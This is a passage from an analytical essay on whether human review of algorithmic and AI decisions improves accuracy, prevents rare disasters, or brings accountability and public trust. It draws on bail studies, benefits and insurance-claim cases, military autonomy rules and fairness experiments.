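Later studies answer part of this objection. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they looked at each age group of defendants separately. In New York City, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes about defendants' risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, explains that he made weaker assumptions about what the judges wanted. A statistical model did better than the judges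 where their mistakes were systematic, but whether replacing all their decisions would be better depended on policy preferences.

### False accusations and faulty scores

In benefits cases, it is sometimes clearer whether a decision was right, because an agency that accuses someone of fraud can reopen the file and check. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of people of cheating on unemployment benefits, often with no human involved. The state's unemployment agency later reviewed the cases and reported in 2017 that about 85 percent of the fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those with some human involvement.

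Staff review probably did not halve the error rate. If 85 of 100 accusations were false, staff who kept all 15 true ones would still have to reject 73 of the false ones, or 86 percent, to bring the error rate down to 44 percent. The doctors reviewing CORA's answers caught 34 percent of the wrong ones. The cases that reached Michigan's staff were probably different to begin with. The figures also leave out any fraud that the system missed. A law requiring the same human involvement in every case could still have left thousands of people falsely accused.

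A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a better test. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. For a time, the software calculated some scores from wrong data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told staff which scores were wrong, but they had other information, including the caller's account, and could notice when a score didn't fit it.

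### Whether reviewers correct discrimination

Under many mandates, reviewers are also supposed to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending tested whether they do. Participants were as likely to follow recommendations from a discriminatory system as those from a system designed to be fair. With the fair system, their final choices were less gender-biased, though their own prejudices still had an effect. In that experiment, the choice of software did more to reduce discrimination than the presence of a reviewer.

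Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran online experiments in 2019 in which laypeople predicted how criminal defendants would behave. People who saw a risk score predicted better than people who didn't, but worse than the score alone. They were also poor at judging the score's accuracy and their own. Seeing the scores led them to rate black defendants as riskier and white defendants as less risky. Green's case against human oversight relies on such research. These participants had no legal training and no real defendant in front of them, but most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did no better at choosing when to depart from a score.

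### What an override rate can reveal

Staff in Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending, and they reportedly disagreed with it in only about 3 percent of cases. Critics cite this as evidence of rubber-stamping, but a low rate could also mean that the tool is good, as with the 5 percent for VioGén, the Spanish police tool.

Higher rates are no easier to interpret, as the American courts show.

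| Setting | Recommendations the judges departed from | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | 18 percent | 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm |
| Bail, Dane County, with the score shown | 25 percent | The judge made fewer unnecessary demands for bail than the score alone |
| Sentencing, Virginia, low-scoring offenders | 56 percent | No robust fall in reoffending |

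The judges who outperformed the algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city overrode it about as often as the other judges did, at similar scores and for defendants who seemed similar. A regulator could not have told the two groups apart by counting overrides.

Override rates can be more informative when reviewers do the same job with the same tool. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that hiring managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires. But the researchers could tell this only because they knew how the hires had turned out. An override rate might reasonably prompt an inspector to review some files, but she would still have to find out whether the overrides were right.

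### What the better judges did differently

The better judges in the mid-Atlantic city were similar to their colleagues in demographics, politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They used the facts behind the score in much the same way as their colleagues, but differed in how they used information that the algorithm ignored.

Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the facts the algorithm used. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so their departures from their usual pattern seem to have reflected something real about the defendants. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their decisions, which suggests their departures were mostly noise. *Man and machine* describes a similar result from earlier bail research, in which a model trained to imitate judges did better at reducing crime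 than the judges themselves.

In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to the warnings that court staff had added to the report. When releasing people, the weaker judges relied more on money bail, while the better judges more often required counselling or treatment. Some of this can perhaps be taught, and the researchers suggest training judges to consider a defendant's finances before setting bail.

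Lack of time doesn't explain the difference, because all the judges worked in the same rushed system. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant appearing by video. More time might still have helped the weaker judges, but none of these court studies gave some judges more time than others, so the case for longer reviews rests on other evidence.

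Judges may hear that someone they released committed a crime, but they never learn that someone they jailed would have behaved well. The weaker judges also overreacted to single cases. After handling the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, even though the case gave them almost no useful information. This brought no detectable improvement in results. In the laboratory, reviewers seemed to do better when they learned the right answer after each case. Courts can't offer that, but they could regularly show judges outcome totals for everyone they release, so that one shocking case has less influence.

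Incentives can also change how often people override recommendations without improving the overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct among defendants hardly changed throughout.

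A recommendation can also protect a lenient judge from blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Her results are consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistake when they followed the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac suspect something similar in Virginia, where sentences for sex offenders fell after the state introduced a risk score that could only authorise longer ones. A judge who gives a low-scoring defendant a lenient sentence can point to the score if the defendant reoffends.

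All these scores are old by the standards of current AI. Virginia's dates from 2002, and the bail studies use data from before the pandemic. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, the facts behind the Dane County score and asked it to make the bail decisions. Its decisions required bail unnecessarily more often than the judge's did, but Llama 3 is now well behind the best models. None of these court studies tested judges reviewing a language model's recommendations.

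Language models might remove some of the better judges' advantage. Much of the information those judges had and the algorithm lacked was already in the written report, such as notes on mental illness or homelessness. A points score can't use a note like that unless somebody has assigned it points, but a language model can read it. Before changing anyone's bail, a court could test the model on old reports to see whether it uses such notes as well as the best judges did or gives them too much weight, as the other judges did.

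## Military rules and the problem of rare disasters

A bail court decides thousands of similar cases a year, so researchers can look for patterns in its mistakes. Armed forces also rely on people to stop mistakes that may happen once a decade or have never happened, such as starting a nuclear war because of a false alarm. Many people consider preventing such mistakes the best reason for human review, but it is the hardest to test with trials and error rates.

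### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is a Pentagon policy rather than a statute. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every attack. The Pentagon may build autonomous weapons, which the directive defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Human judgment can come earlier, when a commander decides where, when and against what to use one.

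A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and prioritise targets, but its users must intend it to attack only targets that an operator has selected. One example is a homing missile that a crew fires at a particular tank and does not control after launch.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and senior officials must approve them again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, which may arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need, though Congress now requires notice of any waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

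The directive requires more evidence than most civilian mandates do. Before a weapon enters service, the officials must verify that its controls, doctrine and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment. Testers must also try it in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. But the directive doesn't require a comparison of results with and without the operator, or set a maximum failure rate.

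The directive doesn't define "appropriate" either. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the phrase ambiguous when it revised the directive. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase had been central to the American position at the UN, so changing it would have been very significant.

Some weapons can operate autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out. The directive also excludes software that isn't part of a weapon. A program that suggests which buildings to bomb can therefore fall outside it, even if the pilots who drop the bombs never question its suggestions. A House bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used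 for Targeting and Planning*.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked how the Pentagon would protect people if the new version curtailed human judgment (Gallego, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, so the 2023 wording may have been replaced.

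### Nuclear weapons

In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Under that principle, somebody must act before a launch can happen, and a lack of objections isn't enough.

This is a statement of policy with no penalty attached. The principle concerns how officers carry out the president's decision, so it doesn't bar AI from helping to produce the warning that prompts that decision. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a flat ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for nuclear targeting, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill,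 but the Senate's bill had only cleared committee, as Cooper and Burke (2026) explain in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

### The talks in Geneva and Shenzhen

Campaigners at the UN have mostly asked for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes said this requires predictable technology, accurate information for the user, a real chance to intervene in time, and someone accountable. They thought a person who fires whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, doesn't have meaningful control. American diplomats have preferred "judgment" to "control", because a commander can exercise judgment over an attack without controlling everything the weapon does.

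Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), in October 2026 the chair of one of the convention's committees proposed negotiating a treaty, with a draft due by 2028, and 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes the failure to get a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

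After an all-night session that ended on 21 November, the parties agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) described the same result more favourably, as a decision to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to write them.

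Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Being "involved" could mean choosing every target or just switching the system on.

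### May a machine decide to kill?

In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, accepted that autonomous weapons might one day comply with the laws of war and might even save lives. But he argued that if it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, no level of technical skill can make it right. He thought a human should deliberate before a life is taken, which applies the general argument from dignity to decisions to kill.

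The International Committee of the Red Cross reached a similar conclusion about human targets. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people, and any whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. It would allow others under strict limits, for example against military objects in places without civilians. So even the Red Cross wouldn't require a person to approve every shot a ship's defences fire at a missile.

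Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, bases his argument for autonomous weapons on how badly people behave in war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he cited a US Army survey in which about a tenth of the soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq reported mistreating civilians. A robot doesn't feel fear or want revenge, and because it doesn't need to protect itself, it can hold its fire until it is sure of a target. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would veto any attack that broke the rules. He thinks there would be a moral case for using such machines if they could spare more civilians than soldiers do, and he has supported a moratorium until somebody shows that they can.

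Arkin's argument is powerful because a civilian killed by a frightened soldier's mistake gains nothing from the fact that the soldier is human. Heyns's supporters can reply that some ways of killing are wrong even if they reduce total deaths, but their principle would also count against a person who approves a strike after a few seconds.

However, Arkin's argument depends on total civilian deaths falling, and a lower risk per strike doesn't guarantee that. Suppose AI halves the expected civilian deaths from each strike, but makes targets so easy to find that an air force carries out three times as many strikes. Civilian deaths would then rise by half. A regulator who tested only the accuracy of individual strikes would miss this increase.

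### How human reviewers have performed

In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries in the Iraq war shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery classified a returning British Tornado as an incoming missile, and the Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and that their training had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. On 2 April, another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the battery's operators were reacting to a missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be ready, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode. Between the two incidents, an American pilot attacked a Patriot radar that was tracking his F-16, but nobody was hurt.

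The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. Human reviewers had been present and failed, but the board still recommended more operator involvement.

Stanislav Petrov's case is the famous success of human review. On 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre when its satellite system showed five American missile launches. He reported the alert as a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radar showed nothing. Investigators blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and other people would have had to act on his warning, so nobody knows whether he prevented a war. But he rejected a wrong alert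 for good reasons, using relevant knowledge that the satellite system didn't have.

Reports on Gaza describe much weaker human review. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham wrote in *+972 Magazine* that a system called Lavender had flagged up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man, and the sources said the army knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

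The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that the system exists, but they dispute its purpose and the quality of the review. If the officers' account is accurate, checking the target's sex could have caught only a small share of the errors.

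The evidence from Iran is less complete. In the American and Israeli war that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

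Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many teams can work at once, so we can't tell from this pace how long anyone spent on the school. If the records were out of date, a careful reviewer checking the target against the same records might have approved it too.

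### Why a clean record proves little

These cases can't tell anyone how often reviewers prevent disasters, because nobody has counted all the occasions on which they might have. Even a perfect record would leave a good deal of doubt. Suppose a weapon makes *n* independent decisions, each with the same chance *p* of causing a disaster. The chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians commonly set that chance at 5 percent:

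*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

If *n* cases pass without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A thousand clean cases therefore rule out only rates above about 1 in 333. To show that a rate is below 1 in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 clean cases, or about 474,000 cases in total if a single disaster occurs.

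Good systems can also fail this test. A weapon with a true disaster rate of 1 in 200,000, twice as safe as required, has only about a 22 percent chance of getting through 300,000 cases without one.

The rule's assumptions rarely hold in war. A software update or a new enemy tactic may change the failure rate. One outdated database can affect hundreds of targets at once, so the decisions aren't independent. A record may also look clean only because nobody checked afterward who was in the building.

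A system that rarely fails can still cause disasters if it makes enough decisions. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft in 2003. If there were three million, a failure rate of one in a million would produce three incidents on average.

Showing that a reviewer reduces such a rate is even harder. Suppose an AI alone causes a disaster in 1 of every 100,000 decisions, and a reviewer would prevent half of them. A trial would need about 4.7 million decisions with the reviewer and another 4.7 million without her to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. About 70 disasters would happen during the trial, so no ethics committee would approve it.

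Measuring average accuracy can't replace such a trial. The reviewer in the earlier example added 85 errors per 10,000 decisions, or 8,500 per million. If she also prevented five disasters per million decisions, keeping her would be worthwhile only if one disaster was more than 1,700 times as bad as an ordinary error. A nuclear war is easily that much worse than a wrongly refused loan. But a study of 10,000 decisions would probably include no disasters, so it would detect only the 85 added errors.

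### Justifying a backstop without data

A legislature may be right to require human review even if nobody can measure how many disasters it prevents. People buy fire extinguishers without measuring how much the extinguishers reduce their own risk. But the mere possibility of disaster can't be enough to justify the requirement, because a reviewer can cause one too. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's recorded data correctly showed the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might.

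A case for a human backstop therefore needs some reason to think that the human will prevent more harm than they cause. There is good reason to think so for nuclear launches, because a country with missiles on hidden submarines can usually still retaliate if it waits too long, but it can't recall a missile it has launched. Requiring people to act before a launch also adds a barrier, and their inattention can't start a war. In missile defence, waiting can kill the people on the ship being defended, so the same rule could do more harm than good.

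A backstop is also more plausible when her mistakes are independent of the machine's. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 periods of duty, and a reviewer accepts 1 in 100 false alarms. If their errors are independent, a false alarm gets past both only once in 100,000 periods. Testers could check the two rates separately with about 3,000 clean periods and 300 clean drills, instead of 300,000 periods of both together. (The combined confidence would be about 90 percent, since both limits have to hold.)

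If the reviewer relies on the same faulty data as the machine, however, she may approve every false alarm. Petrov could compare the satellite alert with ground radar and what he knew about nuclear strategy. An officer who checks a bombing target only against the database that produced it has no such independent evidence. Before any disaster happens, a regulator can ask what information the reviewer has that the machine lacks.

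This supports human control of nuclear weapons much better than it supports having a bank clerk review loan decisions. One bad loan decision isn't a catastrophe, and monitoring the totals is a better way to catch a model that wrongly refuses thousands of people.

### Someone who almost never has to intervene

People who review reliable machines get little practice, so they may lose skill, as the Polish endoscopists perhaps did. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators need that skill most in the cases the machine can't handle, which engineers leave to them. Watching is also hard in itself, and automation bias makes the problem worse. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour.

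It therefore matters a great deal what happens when the operator does nothing. A distracted operator lets a Patriot battery in automatic mode fire, whereas a distracted officer prevents a launch that requires human action. Requiring action doesn't remove the danger, because a tired officer can follow an on-screen instruction to turn a key, but it doesn't depend on somebody noticing a rare error within a minute.

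Drills can replace some of the missing practice, and planted cases can measure whether operators catch errors, as they do at airports. But planting cases in a live military system is dangerous. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the computers of the American air-defence command and appeared to show a massive Soviet attack, until officers checked the radars and satellites. Simulators are safer, but crews know that nothing real will happen and may behave differently.

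Near misses are another source of evidence, and they are more common than disasters. Liang reports that the Senate committee's bill would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and would require weapons to record how they selected targets. If operators stopped 40 mistaken attacks in a year and the weapons carried out two, investigators could study those cases and check how many correct attacks the operators also stopped. But the records are useful only if people report honestly. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log during the alarm, and an officer who expects a reprimand may not report the next near miss.

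## Does review bring accountability and trust when it adds no accuracy?

People who defend human review despite its poor accuracy figures often say that it makes somebody answerable for the decision and leads the public to trust the decision more. Both claims can be partly tested, the first by checking who was held responsible in past cases where a supervised machine went wrong, and the second by running experiments on what people think of review.

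### The person nearest the machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. She found that blame could fall on someone who had only limited control over what happened. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that in a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame and the technology keeps its reputation. This can happen whether or not a company intends it.

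A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how the operator can end up with the blame. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but she was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board named her inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for having poor safety procedures, supervising its operators weakly and doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a reliable machine. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

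Vasquez could have watched the road, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had designed a job in which people were likely to stop paying attention, and only she was criminally charged.

Civil courts can divide responsibility more finely. In August 2025 a Florida jury held a Tesla driver two-thirds responsible for a fatal crash and Tesla one-third. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone with the car's Autopilot switched on. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly as punishment, and Tesla said it would appeal. In Michigan, the MiDAS software had often accused people of benefit fraud with no human involved. The state agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit, seven years after the accusations stopped.

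These cases are too few to show how courts usually treat reviewers, and two of them concern driving. But Michigan had to pay even though it often had no reviewer, so an organisation can be held accountable without one. A reviewer's signature is of little use to a loan applicant unless the reviewer can explain the refusal, change it or compensate the applicant.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of conditions for which Cigna would cover the test or treatment. According to former employees, doctors then signed off on the mismatches in batches without opening the patients' files. At that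 speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes each.

The signatures mattered because many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. A former executive told ProPublica that some colleagues had doubted that the system was legal, but that Cigna's lawyers had approved it.

Cigna Healthcare (2023) replied that PxDx was simple code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", which sped up payment for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said the software paid most claims automatically and that PxDx denials were less than 1 percent of its total claims. It added that the checks took place after treatment, so nobody went without care, and that most patients owed nothing extra. Cigna also told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without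 examining them, but it didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers.

Whether PxDx counts as AI makes little difference here, because the doctors had the same job as someone reviewing an AI's recommendations. Cigna's points about cost and timing suggest that each denial did limited harm, but they don't explain how a doctor could examine a claim in about a second.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, got a $350 bill after Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test. A Cigna doctor had signed the refusal, one of roughly 60,000 she issued that month. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though a patient would need a test to document one. Seven months after the blood test, an independent doctor read his file and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

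Van Terheyden therefore knew the names of two doctors who had refused his claim, but he got a correct decision only from an outsider who had read the file and had the power to overturn the refusal. Patients later sued Cigna, hoping to turn the case into a class action. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told The Hospitalist that it would probably be difficult, partly because the US Supreme Court has made class actions harder to bring.

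### Penalties that might keep oversight real

Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Personal penalties could give reviewers a reason to slow down, but may only change which mistakes they make. A doctor who expects punishment for approving a bad denial may overturn good ones too. The bail judges who followed more detention recommendations just before elections got no better results.

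Bauer instead models penalties that a company promises to pay its client. Suppose a hospital buys scan readings from a supplier that uses AI, with a radiologist as backup. The hospital can't tell whether the radiologist can still catch the AI's errors, so the supplier promises a fixed payment if the hospital can prove that a reading was wrong. A supplier with good radiologists will seldom have to pay, so it can afford a promise that would ruin a supplier whose radiologists just sign whatever the AI produces.

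The payment has to be larger than the loss, because the hospital won't be able to prove every error:

*smallest adequate payment = loss ÷ chance of proving the error*

If the hospital can prove 80 percent of errors, the payment must be at least 1.25 times the loss. Bauer assumes that errors are harder to prove when the checking software is built on the same underlying model as the software whose work it checks, since both may make the same mistake. If this cuts the share the hospital can prove from 80 to 48 percent, the payment must be at least about 2.1 times the loss.

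Courts may refuse to enforce such a large payment. American contract law compares an agreed payment with the actual or expected loss. Since the *Cavendish* case of 2015, English courts have been able to enforce a payment larger than the loss unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer supposes that an English court might accept preserving human oversight as such an interest, but only if promises of this kind can distinguish good suppliers from bad ones. This condition is circular, because the promises can do that only if people expect courts to enforce them.

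Let *m* be the multiple of the loss that people currently expect courts to enforce. After courts have ruled on a round of cases, the new expectation is:

*new m = 1 + λF(m)*

*F(m)* is the share of cases in which a promise worth *m* times the loss would be large enough. λ is the most a court would add to the loss, which Bauer sets at 3 for England. If people start out expecting more than 1.77 times the loss, the expectation rises over time to 4. If they start out expecting less, it falls to 1, and courts award only the loss itself. No promise can then reassure a client, because proof is never certain. Clients stop paying extra for human backup, and suppliers stop maintaining it.

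A temporary shock can do lasting damage in this model. Bauer describes how insurers began excluding generative AI from their cover in January 2026, which reduces what suppliers can credibly promise. If suppliers could afford to promise only 1.5 times the loss for three periods, expectations would fall past the threshold and stay down after insurance returned. Expectations would recover if the limit lasted only one period.

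Bauer had a computer check part of the mathematics, but he chose the numbers to fit legal sources and earlier modelling rather than estimating them from market data. The legal premise is also untested. He knows of no court that has recognised an interest in preserving this kind of human capability, and a single ruling against it would put England in the same position as the United States. Suppliers might also avoid the problem by writing the payment into the contract as a price adjustment, which English courts don't review as a penalty.

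The loan applicant has no such contract with the bank's software supplier, so the model doesn't help her directly, but the formula applies to her and to Cigna's patients. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 100 claims of $350, and five patients appeal and win. If the insurer has to pay only those five bills, it pays $1,750 and keeps $33,250. Leaving aside administrative costs, wrongful denials would stay profitable until each successful appeal cost the insurer $7,000, or 20 times the bill.

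### Do people find review fairer?

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which Americans judged how fairly a court or arbitrator had treated a fictional man, who always lost. The first had 1,710 participants and covered a camera refund, bail on a drug charge, and sentencing for manslaughter. The second had 5,086 participants and covered only the bail case. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man got a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow how the decision-maker had reached the result. They described both the humans and the algorithms as highly competent.

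The table shows the average change in fairness ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Change to the procedure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The reasoning is easy to follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, an algorithm that held a hearing and reasoned clearly was rated about as highly as a human who did neither. A hearing also raised ratings for algorithms about as much as for humans, which is evidence against the view that a hearing before a machine must seem meaningless.

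The researchers also estimated why people preferred the human. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 percent of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 percent. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John accounted for 12 percent, and beliefs about whether John had a voice for only 2 percent. These estimates need strong assumptions, because the researchers did not randomise what participants believed. But they suggest that people trust human judges partly because they think humans are accurate, so some of that trust is mistaken if the algorithm is more accurate.

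None of the work above tested a person reviewing an algorithm. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two further experiments with 7,651 participants. When a human saw the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, the fairness gap disappeared, even if the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal review makes a flawed system look legitimate.

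People don't always want a human, though. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an online experiment about redistributing money, over 60 percent of participants preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker, yet they rated human decisions more favourably. Nobody in the courtroom experiments was facing jail, and a brief review might reassure people more or less if they were.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) studied the people who use algorithms rather than those affected by the decisions. They asked 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, to predict how American teenagers had ranked in a maths test. Participants chose between predictions from an algorithm and from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Those who had to submit the prediction unchanged chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time, and those who could adjust it chose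 the algorithm 7 percentage points more often.

The adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 percentile points to 18.0. Participants changed 64 percent of the predictions with smaller errors but only 60 percent of those with the largest errors, and they changed the latter by less. They had no more information than the algorithm and never learned the right answers, so it isn't surprising that they couldn't spot its worst mistakes. An expert with other evidence might do better.

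Greater uptake could in principle justify review that lowers accuracy. If the public would accept the bank's model only with a clerk, the relevant figure would be the assistance gain of 70 correct decisions per thousand. But an increase in uptake like the one Sele and Chugunova found would be far too small. If the model alone (900 right per thousand) made 66 percent of the decisions and clerks alone (800 right) made the rest, 866 in a thousand would be right. If the model and a clerk together (870 right) made 73 percent and clerks alone made the rest, about 851 would be right. Uptake would have to reach 94 percent for review to match the 866 correct decisions made without it.

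### Trust that would survive the facts

If applicants trust the clerk's review only because they don't know what it does, the bank benefits from a deception. But the 2026 results don't fit that description neatly. ACLE (2025), an Amsterdam research centre that hosted a talk on an earlier version of the study, reports that the researchers varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief. Even a brief review closed the gap, so people weren't simply imagining a careful judge. They may still have assumed that a quick look catches the worst errors.

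A better test would be to tell participants that the reviewer adds 30 mistakes per thousand decisions and then ask how fair they think the procedure is. Those who still preferred human review would value something other than accuracy, and a legislature could reasonably count that as a benefit. If most participants changed their minds, their earlier trust would be a poor reason for keeping the reviewer.

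Misplaced trust can also do harm. Someone who believes that a doctor has studied her claim has less reason to appeal. Van Terheyden became suspicious because the letter was vague, and as a doctor he could judge it better than most patients could. Public trust helps courts and agencies because people are more likely to obey rules they consider fair, but that obedience also helps keep bad decisions in place.

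### Other ways to get accountability and trust

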